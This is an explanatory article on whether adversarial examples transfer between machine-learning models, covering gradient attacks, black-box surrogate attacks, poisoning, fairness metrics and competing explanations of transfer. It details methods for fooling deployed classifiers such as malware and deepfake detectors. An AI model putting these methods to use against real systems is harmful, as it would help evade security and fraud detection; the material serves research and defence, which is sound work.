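# Do adversarial examples transfer between models, and does transfer hold for fairness constraints?

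## What does it mean for an adversarial example to transfer?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer or one the attacker has chosen. It transfers if it also fools a model other than the one it was built to fool. Transfer matters for security because companies rarely publish the internals of the models they deploy. An attacker who cannot inspect the deployed model (the target) can build a stand-in (the surrogate), develop the attack on it and try the result on the target. Researchers have documented transfer since 2013, mainly for attacks meant to cause errors. Models that help decide on loans or bail may also treat groups of people differently, so some developers build them under constraints that keep the difference small. *Ethical Adversaries* (Delobelle, Temple and colleagues, 2020) left for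 future work the question of whether transfer holds for such constraints.

### Classifiers and gradients

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a lender's model might have two classes, approve and reject. The input x is a list of numbers, called features, that describe an applicant's income, existing debt and years in the current job. The model computes a score from these features, using parameters w learned in training, and approves the applicant if the score exceeds a threshold. The inputs whose score equals the threshold form the decision boundary, and an attacker has to move an input across this boundary to change the decision. An image classifier works similarly, with the brightness of each pixel as a feature and one score for each class.

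The loss, ℓ(y, x, w), measures how wrong a model with parameters w is about an input x whose true label is y. It is small when the model gives y a high score and large when it does not. Training adjusts w step by step to lower the average loss over the training examples. An attacker can use the same calculus to raise the loss by keeping w fixed and changing x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓℓ(y, x, w), has one entry per feature, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that feature increased a little. Moving x slightly along this gradient therefore makes the model more wrong about x.

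The attacker's changes must also stay within a limit, called the perturbation budget, ε. Without it, the attacker could replace the input with a different one. In much of the work on images, no pixel may change by more than ε.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest attack of this kind, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(y, x, w))

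The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For logistic regression, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, this step is the most damaging change the budget permits, but for a neural network it only approximates that change.

Small changes can do this much harm because their effects add up across features. If a linear model has n features and its weights have average size m, the step moves the score by ε · m · n. For a small image with 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the score moves by 19.6, although no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. With the same ε, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a logistic regression model's error rate on images of handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network they trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4%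 of the altered images. People can still read the altered digits, though they would notice the change.

A stronger attack repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as a constrained optimisation problem, to be solved by projected gradient descent:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(y, xₜ, w)) )

Here x₀ is the original input (or a random point near it), α is a step size smaller than ε, and the attacker recomputes the gradient at each new point xₜ. The projection Π moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses were similar. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better.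 This evidence applies to attackers who can compute the target model's gradients, whereas transfer concerns attackers who cannot.

### Attacking a model from outside

Attacks differ in what the attacker can alter and what the attacker can see. An evasion attack alters inputs to a trained model, and both formulas above describe evasion. A poisoning attack adds or alters training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) explains that poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to work out how the trained model would change as each poisoned example changes.

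A white-box attacker has the target model's parameters and gradients, and a black-box attacker has neither. Papers differ on whether a black-box attacker can query the target. In the glossary of Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, the black-box attacker can observe the target's outputs, whereas Demontis and colleagues study an attacker who cannot query the target at all. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, divide black-box attacks by the access they need. Some search for an adversarial example using the target's scores, some use only its final labels, and transfer attacks need no contact with the target until the attacker submits the finished input.

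In the version that Demontis and colleagues analyse, a transfer attack runs as follows.

1. The attacker collects a surrogate dataset, ideally from the same population as the target's training data. For the lender's model this might be a set of old loan records from another bank.
2. The attacker trains a surrogate on these data. The attacker knows which features the target uses, but not its training data, its parameters or even what type of model it is.
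3. The attacker crafts the adversarial example on the surrogate with a gradient attack, putting the surrogate's parameters ŵ where the formulas have w.
4. The attacker submits the altered input to the target.

For poisoning, the attacker instead slips the crafted examples into the data from which the target will learn.

This procedure doesn't guarantee success, because the attacker increases the surrogate's loss and can only hope that the target's loss rises too. For a small step, whether it rises depends largely on gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients at the same input. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. When it is negative, a small step along the surrogate's gradient lowers the target's loss. Why the gradients of separately trained models would align is a separate question.

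### The discovery of transfer

Attacks on spam filters and similar systems, including attacks that used surrogates, predate deep learning. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The features were counts of keywords in the file's structure. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but removing them tends to break the file, so the attack only added them. With full knowledge of a linear detector, an attacker could get almost every malicious file past it by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The attack succeeded only slightly less often when the attacker knew just the detector's type and features and trained a surrogate on 100 sample files, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on. Those files were labelled by querying the detector, which a strict transfer attack would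 not do, but the true labels gave similar results because the detectors classified nearly all the files correctly.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) drew wide attention to transfer with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which also gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. To test whether such changes exploited accidents of one network's training, they split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Of the examples built to fool one network every time, only 5.9% fooled the other, compared with 2.4% errors from random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes from an average of about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the figure rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3% errors. So the direction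 of the change carried over between networks that shared no training images, but the smallest change that worked on one was usually too small to fool the other.

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples faster to produce by replacing a slow search with a single gradient computation. They also offered a first explanation of transfer, which was that different models learn similar weights on the same task. Adversarial examples also transfer between types of model, though unevenly. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) crafted adversarial images of digits against a logistic regression model and found that a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes, misclassified 91.43% of them. Their neural network was much harder to fool, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the examples crafted on another type of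 model.

All these experiments gave the attacker a supply of realistic data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, largely removed that requirement by letting the target label the data. They had the company MetaMind train a digit classifier through its online service, which returned only labels. Starting from 150 images, they asked the service for labels, trained a substitute network on the answers, shifted each image in a direction in which the substitute's output was changing, and sent the shifted images back for labelling. After six rounds the substitute classified 81.20% of test digits correctly, compared with the target's 94.97%, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples built on the substitute. When they began with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy was only 67.00%,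 and the target still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples. Unlike the kind of attack that Demontis and colleagues describe, which needs no queries, this one needs several thousand, which a service can count, limit or charge for.

### Counting transfers

The percentage of examples that transfer depends on what the researchers count. From here on, "transfer rate" means the share of attacked inputs for which the attack changes the target model's decision. This follows the formal definition by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, which compares the target's outputs before and after the attack. Wang and colleagues count every altered input that the target gets wrong, including those it already got wrong before the attack. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, take the examples that fooled the surrogate and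 calculate the share that also fool the target.

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 inputs and fools the surrogate on 800. The target gets 450 of the 1,000 wrong, including 416 of the 800 that fooled the surrogate. On 50 of the 450, the target gave the same wrong answer before the attack. If its decision changed only on the other 400, the transfer rate is 40% (400 of 1,000). Wang and colleagues' measure gives 45% (450 of 1,000), and Gu and colleagues' gives 52% (416 of 800).

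An attack's success on the surrogate is a poor guide to how well it transfers. Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 photographs using two well-known image networks, ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target. A single gradient-sign step fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of the images and the target on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps with the same total budget fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but the target on only 36.5%, because the extra steps fitted the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate.

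Counting changed decisions requires no true labels, which is an advantage when studying fairness because some fairness measures do not require them either.

### Measuring fairness between groups

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups whose outcomes we compare. The table shows hypothetical decisions by the lender's model on 200 applicants from two groups.

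| | Privileged group | Unprivileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 60 | 42 |
| Would repay | 70 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 56 | 35 |

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, and A for the group, with A = 0 for the privileged group and A = 1 for the unprivileged one. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the groups' approval rates:

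|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)| = 0.60 − 0.42 = 0.18

The disparate impact ratio divides the same two rates, with the unprivileged group's on top:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Delobelle and colleagues (2020) report that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applied a four-fifths rule in employment cases, under which it could find disparate impact only if the ratio was 0.8 or less. The table is about lending, so the rule is only a benchmark here, but a ratio of 0.70 would be below its threshold.

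The equal opportunity gap compares approval rates only among people whose true label is favourable, here those who would repay:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)| = 56/70 − 35/50 = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10

One of these gaps can close while the other grows or stays the same. If the lender approved exactly the applicants who would repay, the equal opportunity gap would be zero, but the approval rates would be 70% and 50%, so the demographic parity gap would grow to 0.20. Conversely, the lender could close the demographic parity gap by approving 18 more people from the unprivileged group, all of whom would default, and the equal opportunity gap would stay at 0.10. Delobelle and colleagues report this as a standing criticism of demographic parity, which ignores who is qualified. A practical weakness of equal opportunity is that a lender never learns whether the people it rejected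 would have repaid.

The table also distinguishes error-directed attacks, which are meant to raise the target's error rate, from fairness-directed attacks, which are meant to widen a gap between groups. Suppose an attack turns ten approvals into rejections in each group. The approval rates fall to 50% and 32%, and the demographic parity gap stays at 0.18, although the ratio drops to 0.64. If the attack instead turns ten approvals into rejections in the unprivileged group alone, it changes half as many decisions, but the gap widens to 0.28. A high transfer rate is therefore weak evidence of whether an attack's effect on fairness has transferred, and researchers have to measure that effect separately.

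### Where a fairness constraint can act

A fairness constraint limits or penalises a gap between groups, and a target built under one is a fairness-constrained target. Delobelle and colleagues, summarising earlier work on discrimination in data mining, write that developers have intervened in the data, the learning algorithm and the resulting model.

A constraint on the data changes what the model learns from but not the learning algorithm. For instance, the lender could give extra weight in training to past borrowers from the unprivileged group who repaid their loans, so that group membership and repayment are no longer correlated in the weighted data.

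Gradient reversal is an example of a constraint in training. The network has a set of shared layers that feed two branches, one predicting the outcome Y and the other predicting the protected attribute A. Training works on the combined loss

L = E(X, Y) − λ · D(X, A)

where E is the loss for predicting the outcome, D is the loss for predicting the attribute, and λ sets how much the second counts. The attribute branch learns to identify the group as well as it can. On the way back from that branch to the shared layers, the training procedure flips the sign of the gradient, which pushes the shared layers towards a representation in which the branch cannot identify the group. The penalty thus falls on the predictability of the group, and the gaps defined above shrink only indirectly, if at all.

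Gradient reversal can also fail to remove the attribute it targets. Delobelle and colleagues tried it on COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants that records race and whether each person reoffended within two years. They scored predictions of race on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The branch inside the network scored 0.44, which suggested that the method had worked. But a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representation scored 0.92, compared with 0.71 for a network trained without a constraint. The shared layers prevented one particular branch from predicting race, but still encoded race more clearly than the unconstrained network did. Training a target under a constraint therefore does not prove that the target is fair, and any test of transfer has to begin by measuring the target's actual gap.

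A constraint on the outputs is applied after training and does not change the model. Where the law allows it, the lender could lower the approval threshold for the unprivileged group until 18 more of its members received loans, which would bring the demographic parity gap in the table to zero. If exactly five of those 18 would repay, the equal opportunity gap would close as well. Separate thresholds shift the decision boundary for each group but don't change the score or its gradient, so an altered input moves the score exactly as far as it did before. Constraints on the data or in training, however, change the model's parameters and therefore the gradients that an attacker's surrogate has to match.

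## Why does an attack on one model work on another?

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula that splits the damage from a transferred attack into the target's sensitivity and how closely its gradients align with the surrogate's. The formula takes this alignment as given. Other researchers have tried to explain why the gradients of separately trained models align, but disagree about whether the cause is mainly the data or how networks store what they learn.

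### The loss increase under a transferred attack

Here g is the target's loss gradient at an input x, and ĝ is the surrogate's. The attacker adds a change δ to x. In this derivation, the budget ε limits the Euclidean length ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of δ's squared entries.

The derivation starts by treating the target's loss near x as a straight line:

ℓ(y, x + δ, w) ≈ ℓ(y, x, w) + δ · g

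The dot product δ · g multiplies the change in each feature by the rate at which the loss rises with that feature, and adds up the results. The attacker doesn't know g, and so picks the δ that does most damage to the surrogate. Among all changes of length ε, the one with the largest dot product with ĝ points along ĝ:

δ̂ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Inserting this change into the target's approximate loss gives the increase that the transferred attack causes:

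Δℓ = δ̂ · g = ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · R, with R = (ĝ · g) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖)

R is the gradient alignment. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. A white-box attacker uses the target's gradient g, so R = 1 and the loss rises by ε‖g‖. R is therefore the fraction of the white-box increase in loss that the transferred attack achieves.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4), the target's is (4, 3) and ε = 0.1. Both gradients have length 5. The attacker changes the input by (0.06, 0.08), which raises the target's loss by 0.06 × 4 + 0.08 × 3 = 0.48. A white-box attack would change the input by (0.08, 0.06) and raise the loss by 0.50. The ratio of the two increases, 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, equals the alignment between the gradients, 24/25. If the loss must rise by 0.49 to flip the decision, the white-box attack succeeds but the transferred one fails.

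The fraction depends on what the budget limits. If each feature may change by up to 0.1, as in the fast gradient sign method, only the signs of the gradient matter. The two models' gradients have the same signs, so both attackers choose (0.1, 0.1) and raise the loss by 0.7. If the budget instead limits the sum of the changes, the best attack changes only the feature with the largest gradient entry. The attacker using the surrogate changes the second feature and raises the loss by 0.3, while the white-box attacker changes the first and raises it by 0.4. The transferred attack therefore achieves 100% of the white-box loss increase under the per-feature limit and 75% under the limit on the sum, compared with 96% under the earlier budget.

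The other factor, ‖g‖, depends only on the target model. Regularisation, a training penalty that usually discourages large weights, tends to shrink ‖g‖, which weakens both white-box and transferred attacks. The algebra would also work if another smooth quantity replaced the loss, such as a smooth measure of the gap between groups.

### Surrogates with unstable losses

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor that the formula leaves out. A practical attack takes many steps and stops near a local peak of the surrogate's loss. Had the attacker trained the surrogate on a different sample from the same population, that peak might have been somewhere else, in which case it is a poor guide to the target. They measure this instability by the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point:

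V = E[ℓ(y, x, ŵ)²] − (E[ℓ(y, x, ŵ)])²

The averages run over surrogates trained on different samples. A flexible model with little regularisation tends to have a high V, because its loss surface has many bumps that depend on the particular training examples. This would fit Wang and colleagues' result that ten small steps fooled the surrogate more often than one large step but transferred less often.

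### The same derivation for poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker moves a poisoned training point x_c to raise L, the trained model's loss on clean validation data. Approximating L as linear in x_c gives the same product of budget, gradient size and alignment, except that the gradients are now those of L with respect to x_c.

The poisoned point affects this loss only through the parameters that the model learns. To trace the effect, Demontis and colleagues use the fact that training stops where the training objective 𝓛 has zero gradient with respect to w. If x_c moves a little, w has to move too in order to keep that gradient at zero. Working out how far w moves, and what this does to L, gives

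∇L = −(∇ₓ∇_w 𝓛) (∇²_w 𝓛)⁻¹ ∇_w L

where ∇ₓ is taken with respect to x_c. From right to left, the terms describe how the validation loss responds to the parameters, how easily the parameters move away from their trained values, and how hard the poisoned point pulls on them. A poisoning surrogate therefore has to resemble the target in how it responds to new training data.

### Tests on digits, malware and faces

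Demontis and colleagues tested the evasion formula on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a separate 5,900, then attacked 1,000 test images. The surrogates were linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge regression (another linear method) and small neural networks. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, served only as targets because they have no useful gradient. The researchers trained a simpler and a more complex version of each model, mostly by varying the regularisation.

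The results supported all three factors. With a budget of 1, a white-box attack raised error to 96% for the weakly regularised linear support vector machine, but to only 19% for the strongly regularised one. Across pairs of surrogate and target, alignment correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of transferred to white-box error. Attacks built on surrogates with a more stable loss also transferred better on average.

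Gradient alignment varied widely, even between models of the same type. Two weakly regularised linear support vector machines trained on different images had an average alignment of 0.14, while two strongly regularised ones had 0.88. The weakly and strongly regularised models classified clean digits about equally well, so similar accuracy does not guarantee similar gradients.

The Android malware models were trained on 30,000 apps, each described by 5,000 features that were either present or absent. The attack added at most 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps and removed none, so that the malware would still work. The main findings held, but the correlation between alignment and the error ratio fell to 0.69. This may be because a feature can only switch from absent to present, so no change is small enough for a straight-line approximation to be reliable.

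For the poisoning tests, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers on 500 digits and added as many as 125 poisoned ones. Here, a surrogate's resemblance to the target mattered more than its stability, and the best surrogates were usually regularised about as strongly as the target. Some transferred attacks even did more damage than the white-box attack. The linear formula does not allow this, because R cannot exceed 1, but a real attack searches step by step, and a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a higher maximum of the target's loss.

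They repeated the poisoning tests on photographs of six famous people, training classifiers on 300 images to tell one person from the other five. The results were broadly similar, except that simpler and more complex surrogates no longer differed clearly in how well their attacks transferred. They suspected the training sets were too small.

These experiments are good evidence for the formula on two-class problems with simple models. The neural networks in the digit evasion tests had two hidden layers of 50 units each, and none of the poisoning surrogates was a neural network. The experiments also don't show where alignment comes from. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that different models learn similar weights, but the survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) cites later work in which models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did not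 have similar weights.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many perpendicular directions lead from an input to a wrong answer. Suppose a change of length ε fools the model whenever its cosine with the gradient is at least α. At most 1/α² perpendicular directions can have a cosine that large, because the squared cosines between perpendicular directions and any one vector sum to at most 1. The researchers proved that this many exist if the input has enough features.

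They counted such directions for two fully connected networks trained on digits, allowing changes of length up to 5. On average, about 44 perpendicular directions fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of them also fooled the target. By the formula, each of 44 directions has a cosine of about 0.15 with the gradient, so when large changes are allowed, a change can succeed even if it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time.

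The overlap was smaller for two convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. About 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only 2 fooled the target, though random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time. If two models each have many adversarial directions, they are likely to share some, and an attack along a shared direction will transfer.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. For two neural networks, an attack had to move a digit an average of 1.64 to cross the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary was on average 0.32 nearer or farther in the same direction. When the target had been through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, the average difference grew to 0.63. An attack of length 5 goes well past both boundaries. This also helps explain why, in the early experiment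 by Szegedy and colleagues, the smallest successful changes rarely transferred but enlarged versions often did.

One of the team's experiments suggests that the data causes different models to have nearby boundaries. The team shifted images of 3s and 7s along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, without using a surrogate model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. All these models had learned to rely, to different degrees, on the same difference between the classes.

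Tramèr and colleagues then built a case in which transfer fails. They edited the images so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels to tell the digits apart, but a linear model cannot use this pattern. Before the edit, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each model, but those that worked on one failed on the other. Two models can therefore be accurate and fragile on the same task without sharing a weakness, if they rely on different patterns.

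### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, developed the idea that models share a weakness because they rely on the same patterns. They define a feature broadly, as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

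E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It helps on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can reverse what it indicates. Standard training rewards any useful feature, including patterns too faint for people to notice. If such patterns are properties of the data, models trained on different samples will tend to learn the same ones, and an attack that reverses them in one model will also reverse them in another.

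The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image so that a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, because a picture of a dog may be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

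With wrong classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7%. The small changes must therefore have carried information useful for classifying real photographs, which would be surprising if they exploited only quirks of the first network.

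To connect this to transfer, they trained five network designs on the harder dataset, which they had built by attacking a ResNet-50. When a design learned more from this dataset, attacks from the ResNet-50 also tended to fool its normally trained version more often. This fits the idea that transfer comes from shared fragile features, but five designs are a small sample, and a design that learns well from these images might resemble ResNet-50 in other ways.

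Ilyas and colleagues also cite a counter-case by Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial changes that don't transfer and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. This shows that some adversarial examples have another cause, and it supports their explanation of the ones that do transfer. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions the sharp division between fragile and robust features, arguing that both rely on the same underlying patterns.

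### Interference inside the network

A more recent explanation is based on how networks store features. A feature here is a concept that the network represents as a direction in the space of its internal activations. A layer with m dimensions can hold only m perpendicular directions, but networks often represent more concepts than that by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. ResNet-18, for example, distinguishes 1,000 classes of photograph using a final representation with 512 dimensions.

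Overlap causes interference. If feature i has activation aᵢ and unit direction vᵢ, a later layer that reads feature j receives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

Few features are active at once on ordinary inputs, so the interference between them stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many overlapping features, in a combination that natural data never produces, until the total interference changes the model's decision.

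In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this on an artificial task. Each input held one block of numbers per class, and the correct class was the one whose block had the largest total. A linear network had to pass this information through fewer dimensions than there were classes. The researchers could recompute the correct answer after every change to the input, so they counted an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed and the correct one did not.

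In this network, the input change of a given length that most raises class k's score relative to class j's is proportional to Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j). The matrix Wₑ maps the input to the internal representation, and w_k and w_j are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Attacks found by projected gradient descent had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this predicted direction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

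To study transfer, the researchers varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. A network keeps features that often occur together from interfering with each other, so stronger correlations leave it fewer ways to arrange the directions that represent features. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Transfer rose to 33% when the researchers correlated classes in pairs, and to 98% when they correlated all the classes in a ring, which forced the networks into nearly identical arrangements. Rotating an arrangement doesn't affect transfer, because the overlaps between features stay the same, and so does the best attack on the input.

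Stevinson and colleagues tested whether interference predicts the structure of attacks on image classifiers. They compared the overlaps in a network's final layer with how attacks affected classes other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had to represent ten classes in two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, so the correlation was strongest in a model that few people would deploy. However, different training runs produced similar overlaps, and classes that look alike tended to lie close together. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

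In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied small networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made these networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also studied adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, where they could not measure superposition directly. Instead, they measured how accurately another model could reconstruct the network's activations from a small number of features. Reconstruction was more accurate for the more robust versions, as they had predicted, though this is indirect evidence.

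### Where the accounts agree and compete

These accounts are compatible with the formula from Demontis and colleagues and help to explain its alignment term. In the linear network that Stevinson and colleagues studied, the gradient of the difference between the two class scores is Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j), so networks with the same overlaps have the same gradient for that difference. Two models that rely on the same fragile patterns should also have gradients that point towards those patterns. In either case, we would expect to find the shared directions that Tramèr and colleagues counted.

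The accounts also agree that similar training data should make transfer more likely, because the data determine which patterns are predictive and which features occur together. Similarity between networks' internal representations matters only through its effect on what the networks compute. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute exactly the same function with different internal representations. Any attack on the input has the same effect on both, but an attack that directly changes the first network's internal activations will typically fail on the second.

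The main disagreement is about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that fragility depends on the data and the changes the attacker may make. According to Stevinson and colleagues, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with others. The first view suggests removing fragile patterns from the data or training the model to ignore them. The second suggests that giving the network more room for its features, or changing how it arranges them, might help even if the data stay the same.

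The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that adversarial changes contain information about real classes, but it doesn't settle this disagreement. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes activate overlapping combinations of useful features, and that a new network could learn those features from the combinations. The artificial task doesn't settle the disagreement either, because it contains nothing like the faint patterns in photographs. It can show that interference is enough to cause vulnerability, but not how much of the vulnerability of real image classifiers is due to interference.

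Demontis and colleagues found that regularisation made their models harder to attack, but Stevinson and colleagues warn that it may create vulnerabilities. They found that stronger regularisation reduced the number of dimensions an image network used from 29 to 6, while the correlation between interference and attack structure rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Both findings could be true, since regularisation might shrink the gradients and increase the overlaps at the same time, and the net effect could differ between a linear classifier and a deep network.

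Whether shared training data or shared network design matters more may also depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that shared design influenced transfer more for one attack method, while shared training data influenced it more for another. The study did not measure gradients, so its results don't show whether gradient alignment explains the difference.

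### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula treats the target's gradient as constant over the whole change, but a neural network's gradient varies from place to place. *TRS* (2021) bounds this variation with a number β, so that the gradient changes by at most βd between two inputs a distance d apart. The formula's error is then at most βε²/2. If β = 10 in the earlier example, the error for ε = 0.1 is at most 0.05, so the true increase lies between 0.43 and 0.53. For ε = 1, the formula gives an increase of 4.8 with an error of up to 5, so the loss may not rise at all.

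Low gradient alignment is weak evidence of safety when the models are strongly curved. *TRS* notes that two winding decision boundaries can run very close together while the gradients are at right angles almost everywhere. The formula would predict no transfer between such models, yet a change that crosses one boundary could easily cross the other. The paper proves that transfer must be low if the gradients are at right angles and both models are smooth (small β).

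Making a surrogate smoother can leave its gradients less aligned with the target's. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that adversarial training with a small budget makes a network a better surrogate, while a large budget makes it a worse one. They attribute this to the surrogate becoming steadily smoother as its gradients align less with those of normally trained targets. The finding partly conflicts with the conclusion from Demontis and colleagues that smoother surrogates are better on average.

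Measured similarity between ordinary networks can also be very low. *PubDef* (2023), a study of defences against transferred attacks, reports a cosine similarity of 0.04 within a group of normally trained models and concludes that this leaves the generalisation among them unexplained. The linear formula allows transfer at such a low alignment only if the white-box attack would raise the loss by at least 25 times the amount needed to change the decision. The linear approximation may no longer hold for an attack that large.

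Random forests are an extreme case because their output is flat except for sudden jumps, so the target's gradient is zero almost everywhere and the formula predicts no effect. But in the digit experiments, attacks transferred from other models gave the forests error rates of around 50%, even with a small budget. Demontis and colleagues found one tree that classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and as a 9 otherwise. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because the attack changed nearly every pixel a little, it was likely to cross such a threshold somewhere in each tree. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where the attack could change only a few features.

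## When does transfer succeed, and when does it fail?

Transfer depends on the combination of surrogate, target and attack, and a similarity between surrogate and target that matters a lot for one attack may matter little for another. The clearest evidence comes from *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, a September 2026 study of 60 networks that distinguish real face images from manipulated ones.

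### Shared design, pretraining and data

The researchers trained one detector for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three designs were convolutional networks and three were transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For pretraining, the researchers first trained each network either to classify ImageNet photographs or to recognise faces. Four training sets each contained one kind of manipulation, such as swapped faces or entirely synthetic faces, and the fifth combined all four.

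They then altered 2,000 manipulated images on each detector so that it would accept them as real, and tested them on the other 59. This gave 3,540 ordered pairs of surrogate and target for each of the two attacks. No pixel could change by more than 8/255 of the brightness range. The first attack, AutoAttack, combines several standard searches for adversarial examples. The second, CW-EOT, searches for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise.

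On average, both attacks fooled the detector they were built on more than 99% of the time. AutoAttack fooled other detectors only 7.2% of the time and CW-EOT 19.5%, counting only images that the target had detected before the attack. To see what made transfer more likely, the researchers compared pairs of detectors that shared a characteristic with pairs that didn't, holding the other characteristics fixed. The table shows how many percentage points each shared characteristic added to the transfer rate.

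| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training set | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

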